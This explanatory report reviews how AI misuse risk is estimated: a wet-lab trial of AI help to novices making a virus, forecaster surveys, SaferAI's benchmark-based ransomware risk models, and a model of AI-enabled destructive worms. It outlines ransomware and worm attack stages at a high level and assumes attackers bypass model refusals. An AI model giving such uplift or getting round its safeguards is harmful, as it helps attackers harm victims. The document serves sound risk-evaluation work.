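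The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were lower, so the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. If 6.6% is the true rate for novices without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17.5%. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

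Righetti's threshold for laboratory work is a gain of 10 percentage points. A 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the counts in the table, runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group, which would exclude a gain that large. Hong and colleagues instead give an interval for the ratio of the two rates, from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate is 6.6%, the top of that range puts the AI group's rate at about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points. A 10-point gain was therefore unlikely, but the trial can't firmly rule it out.

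The trial also differed from the one that Righetti had proposed. Most Active Site participants were students, whereas he had proposed graduates, and they had eight weeks instead of three months. But their virus was easier to make, the laboratory supplied the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Active Site's control group also had no AI, whereas his would have had models of 2023 quality. This should have made it easier for AI to show a benefit in Active Site's trial.

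None of this suggests that models of mid-2025 had crossed his threshold, so his estimate of about 1% a year applies to a capability that AI had probably not yet reached. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI. Righetti had put this rate at 1% for science graduates attempting the harder task of making influenza. METR says the success rate without AI was a major point of disagreement before the trial, and expects the new figure to make any larger effect in a future trial easier to interpret.

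### How well the forecasters did

Events in 2028 cannot show whether a forecast of 0.3% or 1.5% was accurate, because even if the higher figure is correct, a year without an epidemic is 98.5% likely. Forecasts of the trial's outcome, however, could be checked against its results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, before the results came out, to predict how many people in each trial group would complete the core tasks.

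| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated both the novices and AI, but the superforecasters came closest. The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double success. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but Parry and colleagues found the same ranking in more than three-quarters of their random resamples.

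The same forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18% and disagreed with one another almost as much.

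The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. Experts in the earlier survey had forecast 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team, and o3 had already done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran theirs. Yet the new forecasters' median matched the earlier survey's baseline, even though their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The two panels differed in make-up, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason not to read the 1.5% as what experts came to believe once AI passed the test.

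Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results of the trial and one another's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The forecasts also moved closer together, although that could be due as much to seeing one another's forecasts as to the evidence from the trial. Participants lowered their estimates of how many novices could make a virus more than they lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, presumably because much of that risk doesn't come from novices.

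The forecasters also estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028 if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts in the first survey gave if half of non-experts could make influenza.

These forecasts change much less with laboratory results than Righetti's model does. A 20-point rise, from 5% to 25%, is twice his threshold but only about doubles the forecasters' estimate. His estimate rises sevenfold, partly because his scenario also includes better attack plans and more frequent attempts, and because he counts smaller epidemics. The forecasters' baseline also includes risks that have little to do with help for novices, which makes the relative increase smaller.

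Parry and colleagues count outbreaks from both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases as human-caused. They give no reason, but this broad definition means forecasters don't have to guess whether investigators would ever establish how an outbreak began. It also makes the effect of AI on deliberate attacks harder to see. Suppose half of the 0.3% risk came from accidents that AI did not affect. An increase to 0.7% would then mean that the risk of a deliberate attack had risen from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold. AI could also change the risk of accidents, for example by leading more inexperienced people to work with dangerous viruses.

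### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details needed for an answer, whereas a novice asking an AI for help has to know which details matter, put the question into words and notice when the answer is wrong. This is difficult even for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of 57 novices working on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but they tended to do worse than the AI models did alone.

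Some participants in Active Site's AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. But participants who used AI more were not more successful at growing cells, so Hong and colleagues suspect that people needed more prompting skill than a four-hour course could teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in writing. Over the weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

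The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis looked at the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing any hands-on work, a problem that an AI system can solve from text alone. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed this step and 12 of them went on to complete the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had chosen both the right pieces and a suitable method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of this smaller group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

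The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with a wrong answer from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect a new trial could show a larger effect.

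This matters for the dispute over hands-on skill, because better models can correct wrong advice but can't give a user practice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial's results for growing cells support that view, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. However, most people failed the other two core tasks with or without AI, which supports the opposite view.

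Risk models that multiply the average success rates of separate steps will underestimate how many people complete every step if the same people tend to succeed at each one. This happened in the trial's internet-only group, where 18% completed the DNA task, 12% completed the virus task, and at least 6.6% completed both. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, about 2% would have completed both.

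### Trials with experts and newer models

People with training may gain more from AI than novices do because they can judge its answers. In two comparisons, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for reconstructing a virus, some using its models and others using only the internet. Scores with AI were 1.82 times as high in one comparison and 1.97 times as high in the other, which used Claude Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the difference between the two ratios is not good evidence that the later model helped more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists another Anthropic trial, in which the ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

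Anthropic ran a trial with 33 participants for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with AI earned 64% of the available points, and those without it earned 37%. Assessors judged no plan fully workable. A plan with one fatal error can earn most of the points and still fail in practice, so a doubled score does not mean a doubled chance of success. None of these expert trials included laboratory work.

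Evidence on how newer models perform in the laboratory is still scarce. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* judged the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical minimum threshold.

Laboratory trials are slow compared with the release of new models. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for major biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster benchmark tests. It also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do with the same model after months of learning to use it and once others have built tools around it.

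The forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected slow change. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a narrow range for a panel that had predicted 27% for the first trial.

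## Cyberattack models driven by benchmark scores

Laboratory trials take months, but most new AI models are released with benchmark scores. SaferAI's cyberattack risk models use these scores to estimate annual damage. Specialists estimate in advance how much AI would help an attacker at each score level, so a developer with a new score can look up the corresponding damage estimate.

The model that SaferAI documents in most detail covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The estimated damage is about $100 million a year without AI, about $250 million with the best AI of late 2025, and about $560 million with AI that solves every task in two hacking benchmarks. Both increases are based on estimates from language models that stood in for experts. Human experts who estimated the same quantities expected much larger increases.

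### The pilot of March 2025

For the pilot, Murray and colleagues studied one step of a longer attack, in which a criminal group that has got into a large US company's network through deceptive emails must create malware and install it there. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts in the pilot estimated how an AI system of a given ability would change that chance.

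Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took, ranging from a few minutes to about a day. An AI system that solves a puzzle with a long first solve time usually solves those with shorter times too, so the hardest puzzle it can solve summarizes its score. They chose five puzzles related to malware, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the attacking group would be to succeed if this were the hardest puzzle its AI system could solve.

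Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. They spent 15 minutes on each puzzle, with half for reading and a first estimate, five minutes for discussion and the rest for a final answer. The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of early 2025, which could reliably solve most puzzles of up to about half an hour, and at 40% to 65% with AI that solved all of Cybench. If nothing else about the attack changed, the expected harm would rise in proportion, to between 1.6 and 2.6 times the baseline.

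The experts' answers varied widely, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question. The experts also had to assume that the group could use the AI system without restriction, either by bypassing the system's refusals or by running its own copy. SaferAI kept that assumption in its later models.

### Nine scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues extended the approach from one step to a whole attack. In their six-stage method, modellers choose scenarios, break each one into quantities that people can estimate, set the baseline, and pick measurements of AI ability to serve as key risk indicators. Experts then estimate how each level of those indicators would change the quantities, and a simulation combines their answers. The method is meant to support statements of the form "a model that scores above this level would, with 90% confidence, cause more than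 $1 billion of damage a year".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. The attackers cover all five levels of a RAND scale, from amateurs to elite state units.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Altering invoices after a phishing email |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion |
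| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Overloading online services |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransomware |
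| Leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Large defence contractor | Stealing weapons designs |

SaferAI looked for scenarios that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion excluded attacks in which SaferAI expected little benefit, so the set can't show how often AI helps attackers.

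SaferAI broke attacks into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the non-profit MITRE that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types. A risk model includes a type of action only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack.

Other modellers have measured the resources each attack step requires instead of its probability of success. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded cases of AI use in cyberattacks and asked how much AI reduces the resources needed for the most demanding steps. The two approaches can give different results, because an AI system that does a week's work in an hour may allow many more attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds. SaferAI's models capture such savings only if the experts remember to raise their estimates of the number of attackers or attempts.

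### Ransomware against a small firm

In the scenario SaferAI describes in full, a crew of about ten people rents ransomware from a larger criminal operator. The crew breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies confidential data and encrypts the firm's files. It then demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. For each quantity, the table gives SaferAI's baseline and the benchmark it later used to estimate AI's effect.

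| Quantity | Best guess | 90% range | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews making such attacks | 10 | 1–40 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 75–500 | BountyBench |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | BountyBench |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | BountyBench |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% | – |
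| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Cybench |
| Gathering the data | 90% | 75–95% | – |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% | – |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% | – |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% | Cybench |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000–400,000 | Cybench |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–1.5 million | Cybench |

Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. If ten crews each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the total damage comes to $102 million a year.

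SaferAI estimated the number of crews by narrowing down a larger total. It assumed that eight operators have 700 crews between them, that about 200 of these have roughly ten members, and that 40% of those 200 attack firms of this size. Of the remaining 80, it assumed that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these get in through software flaws. This leaves nine, which SaferAI rounded up to ten. Some of the percentages are little more than guesses. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%, and using 90% instead of 40% would have doubled the number of crews.

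The number of attempts is harder to find out, because criminals don't report their failures. SaferAI made three estimates. A crew of ten has time for about 150 attempts a year. Records of convicted and leaked groups suggest three to four successes per person per year, which implies 350 attempts for the same crew if one in ten succeeds. A crew that needs one ransom a month to stay motivated would have to make 400 attempts a year, at the same success rate and if 30% of victims pay. SaferAI settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

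The second and third estimates are inconsistent with the rest of the model because they assume a success rate of 10%, while the model uses 6.4%. At 6.4%, the same reasoning gives about 550 and 620 attempts, both above the top of SaferAI's range. At that rate, 200 attempts would yield 13 successes per crew, or 1.3 per person, less than half the number inferred from the records. The baseline may therefore be too low, although the records probably over-represent the most active criminals.

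Recovery costs make up four-fifths of the damage from each successful attack. SaferAI took the recovery figure from the security company Sophos's survey of victims. The average ransom is $550,000 when a victim pays, but only about 30% do. So even if AI doubled the ransoms, the total damage per attack would grow by only a fifth.

As a check, SaferAI scaled up the ransom income of these crews to everyone it believed worked for ransomware operators. The result was $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis had traced for 2024. The similarity supports the estimates of successful attacks and ransom size only in combination, because an error in one could hide an opposite error in the other.

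### How a benchmark score enters

SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark answers. Besides Cybench, it chose BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who reported them. SaferAI used the version in which an AI system has to find the flaw, which is harder than exploiting or repairing a known one.

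BountyBench has no equivalent of the first solve time, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways, merged the lists and asked a human expert to check part of the result. Experts could then answer the same kind of question for both benchmarks.

AI systems don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so SaferAI needed a rule for converting a score into a level. The best BountyBench result it knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five of 47 flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in order of difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the total past 113, so SaferAI treated the system as if it had solved only the 14 easiest tasks. The system had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones, so an expert who imagines a system that reliably solves only the easy tasks is imagining a different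 tool from the one criminals had.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks, which SaferAI treated as the 20 easiest. The hardest of those took the fastest human team 45 minutes. But the human experts had rated only five tasks from each benchmark, and the nearest Cybench task they had rated below that level took 11 minutes. Their estimates for late 2025 of the quantities linked to Cybench therefore apply to weaker AI than existed at the time.

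### Two rounds with nine experts

SaferAI consulted human experts on the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), and superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds of answers. SaferAI skipped the steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, which left ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates per round. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, lower and upper bounds, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

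In the discussion, the experts broadly agreed that an AI system limited to the easy tasks would hardly help anyone break into a network, whereas one that solved the hardest could raise the success rate at that step to nearly 100%. They disagreed about whether AI would create more attackers. Some expected newcomers to start with old ransomware that anyone can download. Others thought the main barriers were trust and reputation rather than technical skill, because a new crew has to win an operator's trust (one operator asked for a deposit of one bitcoin) and needs a name that victims take seriously. Many found it hard to judge from hacking tasks how well an AI system would negotiate a ransom.

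The answers varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of crews, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI. Experts didn't reliably give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.38 on average and close to zero for one expert, so some ranges were probably too narrow.

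SaferAI then fitted a curve to each answer. For probabilities it used beta distributions, which stay between 0% and 100%. For most other quantities it used the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

*(a + 4m + b) / 6*

If the number of crews could be anything from 2 to 60 and is most likely to be ten, the mean is 17.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that person's curves. This preserves links between an expert's answers, since someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to help them succeed. Mixing experts within a run would let high and low answers cancel out and make the final range too narrow.

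### Language models as estimators

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates to cover all nine scenarios, so it used a language model for the other eight. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional roles, such as a network defender and a malware analyst, and had it reason through each question before answering. One human expert checked all the answers for implausible values. SaferAI has released the code, so others can repeat the procedure with newer models.

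SaferAI also ran the procedure on the ransomware scenario, where it could compare the results with human experts' answers. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of other quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. For example, if the number of crews, the number of attempts and the damage per success are each 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

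Nobody knows whether the humans' estimate or the language model's is closer to the truth. The humans' average lies above three-quarters of the simulated outcomes because a few very high results pull it up. The language model's answers sometimes imply less risk from an AI system that can solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that the system could also solve all the easier ones. SaferAI suggests that these answers may reflect how relevant each task was to the attack, instead of what solving it indicates about the system's general ability.

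The next table shows the result of multiplying together the language model's most likely values for the ransomware scenario, the same method SaferAI used to calculate its baseline. The four steps that SaferAI didn't ask about stay at their baseline values.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
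| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The simulation produces lower central figures and very wide ranges. With the best AI of late 2025, the results peak around $103 million a year, and 90% of them lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the results peak at $196 million, and 90% lie between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

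The fair comparison for the $102 million baseline is the $246 million in the table, not the $103 million. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, so the two would differ even if AI had no effect. Most of the best guesses for single steps are above 60%, so the ranges extend further down than up, and a chain of nine such steps usually succeeds less often than the best guesses suggest. The similarity between the $102 million and $103 million figures therefore doesn't show that the AI of late 2025 added nothing.

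### What drives the increase

In the hand calculation, a higher chance of success accounts for more than half of the increase with late-2025 AI, on a logarithmic scale. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the number of crews matters almost as much as the chance of success. Recovery costs and ransoms change little because they depend mainly on the victim's size, backups and insurance.

Running malicious code without being stopped is the step least likely to succeed at every level of AI capability. The language model's estimate of its chance of success rose from 50% to about 60%, then stayed there with more capable AI. The estimate for spreading to other machines rose only from 65% to 71%, since AI can't connect networks that a firm has physically separated. The estimate for getting into the network rose from 60% to 77%, and for gaining administrator rights from 70% to 82%. The human experts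 also thought the AI of late 2025 would help little with spreading, and they thought it would help most with gaining administrator rights. They expected more even gains across the steps from AI that solves both benchmarks.

Risk in this scenario depends much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores. SaferAI suggests that BountyBench tasks are more realistic, which gives experts more information to work with, and that they cover a wider range of difficulty. BountyBench would also have more influence even if the two benchmarks were equally informative, because of the parts of the model SaferAI assigned to it. Its scores determine the numbers of crews and attempts, which have no upper limit, and the chances of success at three steps, which together succeed 21% of the time. If all three became certain, attacks would succeed almost five times as often. The two steps linked to Cybench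 together succeed 52% of the time, so making both certain would less than double the success rate.

No single quantity dominates across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, partly because the language model's reasoning linked more attacks to a greater risk of arrest. AI of late 2025 raised the total risk in seven scenarios, most in the amateur phishing scheme. The size of the increase doesn't consistently rise or fall with the attackers' skill.

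The largest increase, for phishing, has the weakest connection to the benchmarks. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can do that. The language model justified its estimates by citing AI's ability to write personal emails and gather information about victims, which came from its training, not from the scores. A future system could become much better at deception without scoring higher on either benchmark, and SaferAI's model would then leave out the added risk.

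In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the AI of late 2025 appeared to lower the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives a second, statistical reason. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, a PERT distribution from $1 million to $100 million that peaks at $10 million has a mean of $23.5 million, but with the same peak and a range from $5 million to $15 million, the mean is $10 million. This effect may also hide part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

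SaferAI compared some scenarios with small and large victims to find out whether AI lets attackers move on to larger ones. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this. The modelled number of crews attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For sabotage of electricity companies, AI that solves both benchmarks led to more new attackers in the model for the large company than for the small one, but successful attacks on the large company still increased less.

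### What the models hold fixed

All nine models assume that victims defend themselves as well as they did before. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for small firms in the short run, but the argument is less convincing for AI that solves both benchmarks. Such AI was still hypothetical in late 2025, so defenders would have had more time to prepare, and they could use the same systems to find and repair flaws.

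The simulation also treats the quantities as independent once it has picked an expert and a level of AI. SaferAI left out the links between profits, attacks and spending on defence partly because bad estimates of how strong those links are might make the result worse.

The model also counts each attack as either a complete success or a complete failure. If a crew steals a firm's data but fails to encrypt its files, the model counts no damage. The crew could still demand money for keeping the data private, and some groups now do this without encrypting anything. Leaving out these payments makes the estimate of damage per attempt too low.

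SaferAI does not model rare catastrophes separately. It asks experts for a range around the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to factor extremely costly but very unlikely events into such an average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that this could matter a great deal for expected harm, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

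The nine results don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because SaferAI had to define each scenario narrowly to make the questions answerable. The ransomware model covers about 100 of the roughly 3,000 criminals that SaferAI believes work for ransomware operators, and it excludes anyone who gets in with a stolen password. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know the total risk, but estimating it would require many more scenarios. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and considers comparisons between steps and scenarios more useful.

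### Asking for the total directly

Some critics think SaferAI would get better estimates by describing a new AI model to experts in detail and asking how much damage it would cause in a year. Benchmark scores leave out most of what people know about a new model, and the formula ignores most of the ways the world would react. For example, criminals try harder when attacks pay better, the easiest victims run out, and companies and governments step in once losses become severe. New kinds of attack may also appear that no scenario includes. Any of these could change the total more than an error in a single step would, and an expert who estimates the total can at least try to allow for them.

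SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about and that their answers to them are easier to reconcile. Research on elicitation from the 1980s and 1990s also found that people estimate better when they break a question into parts, although SaferAI accepts that this may not apply to cyberattacks. It is also unsure whether the estimates are still better once a simple formula combines the parts. However, defenders could not work out from a single total which step to strengthen, and developers could not work out which ability to test.

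The critics see little value in experts agreeing on each step. They argue that if experts agree on every step but would still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, which the modeller has decided without asking them. SaferAI replies that people who estimate a total may each have a different attack in mind, which would make their disagreement hard to interpret. It concedes that averaging over different assumptions might make the total more accurate, and that it has not tested this.

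Work on biological risk shows no clear advantage to asking forecasters directly for a probability. When Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. SaferAI's simulated range for ransomware with late-2025 AI spans about the same factor, but covers 90% of the results instead of half. A narrower range may only mean that the model has left something out, so the spread alone isn't enough to judge which method is better.

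SaferAI would like to use both methods on the same scenario and correct the detailed model where the results differ, but experts' time is expensive. The comparison would not show which method was more accurate unless someone also measured the actual losses. This is difficult for ransomware, where the published averages that SaferAI collected for a single ransom payment differ by a factor of about five.

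## A model of destructive computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a different kind of attack, the data-damaging worm, using both a detailed model and a direct question about the total. Such a worm spreads from one computer to another without further help from the attacker, and wipes, encrypts or corrupts files on many machines.

A GovAI report estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to produce the hardest part of a destructive worm, the expected damage from the first major attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Experts and superforecasters who directly estimated the total damage expected it to grow two- to fivefold, from a baseline that the report's authors consider implausibly high.

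### The attacks of 2017

The precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, which may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever. WannaCry encrypted files in May 2017 and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine that June. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. It also hit foreign companies with operations in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk, and even some Russian firms.

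Both worms used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for espionage. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the tools and published them in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users had not yet installed it.

Published figures for the cost of worms are often unreliable. Estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm presented at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explained its method. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies and estimated that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because competitors probably gained some of the lost business, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where three-quarters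 of the infections occurred. A rougher calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti trust the study more and settle on about $10 billion.

No comparable study exists for WannaCry. If each of its 230,000 infections had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion, which is an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from the losses of English hospitals gives about $1 billion, which is the figure used in the model.

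Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry spread for only seven hours before a security researcher activated a kill switch in its code, and NotPetya's makers tried to confine it to Ukraine. The report compares four estimates of what versions with fewer limits might have cost.

| Scenario | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry doubles every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours, and no machine has the fix | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
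| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's two billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's for a worm that spreads by email | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third result contains an arithmetic error, because 100 million computers at $500 each come to $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti discount the highest figures because defenders would disconnect and repair their systems during a long attack, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when further computers fail. They conclude that a worst case in 2017 would have cost about $100 billion. Security has improved since then, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for an attack today.

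### One difficult step

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The report calls an exploit "elite" only if it needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's computer, gives the attacker at least administrator-level control, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. The NSA's tools met this standard. The report argues that developing such an exploit is harder than all the other work on a worm combined, so AI that could do it would remove the main obstacle.

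The model's historical evidence is a list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Amateurs and lone professionals probably released many of the worms before 2005, when email filters were weak and most people rarely updated their software. The only worms listed after 2008 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within three months of the 2017 leak of NSA exploits. This pattern suggests that many people would release a worm if they could, and that a shortage of elite exploits stops them.

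Market prices support this. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and the buyers are usually governments. If tens of thousands of lone hackers could make one, the price would collapse. For the paper, an AI model also searched a database of attacks that used previously unknown flaws. It found about four elite exploits in use between 2020 and 2024 and five in 2025 alone, none of them the work of a lone criminal. The paper describes this count as preliminary.

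The same history shows that the rest of the work is hard too. After the leak, anyone could download the NSA's tools, but no lone hacker or criminal group used them to build a comparably destructive worm before most computers were patched. North Korea did build one, but its code was full of errors. Getting elite exploits may therefore be the biggest obstacle, but not the only one. Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI system that could write such exploits would probably also be good at the remaining programming. How much damage the risk model should predict depends heavily on whether that is true.

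A destructive worm might also work without elite exploits. Reviewers of the report suggested that an attacker could combine several weaker exploits, rely on victims to click on something, or use AI to let the worm change its own code as it spreads. The model leaves out all three. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto announced a prototype of an AI-driven worm that had spread across a test network without human help. The researchers believe such a worm could target any known flaw, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). One of them told Scientific American that the worm can learn, whereas earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions. A developer that tested only for elite exploits could miss this threat.

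### The hypothetical and the model

The report defines the AI capability as the result of an assumed study. In this study, researchers find at the end of 2025 that access to the most advanced AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to find the necessary flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time effort. A moderately skilled hacker is a professional with a budget of up to $10,000. The report also assumes that the models have no safeguards and that anyone can download them.

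The model divides attackers into the five levels of the RAND scale that SaferAI also used. For each level, it multiplies the probability that such an attacker can build a data-damaging worm (capability) by the probability that at least one attacker at that level would release it within a year (willingness). If *p* is the product for one level, then

*expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack*

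The part in square brackets is the chance of an attack from at least one level. The model includes only the first major attack of the year because that attack would change the risk of later ones, by prompting better security or inspiring imitators.

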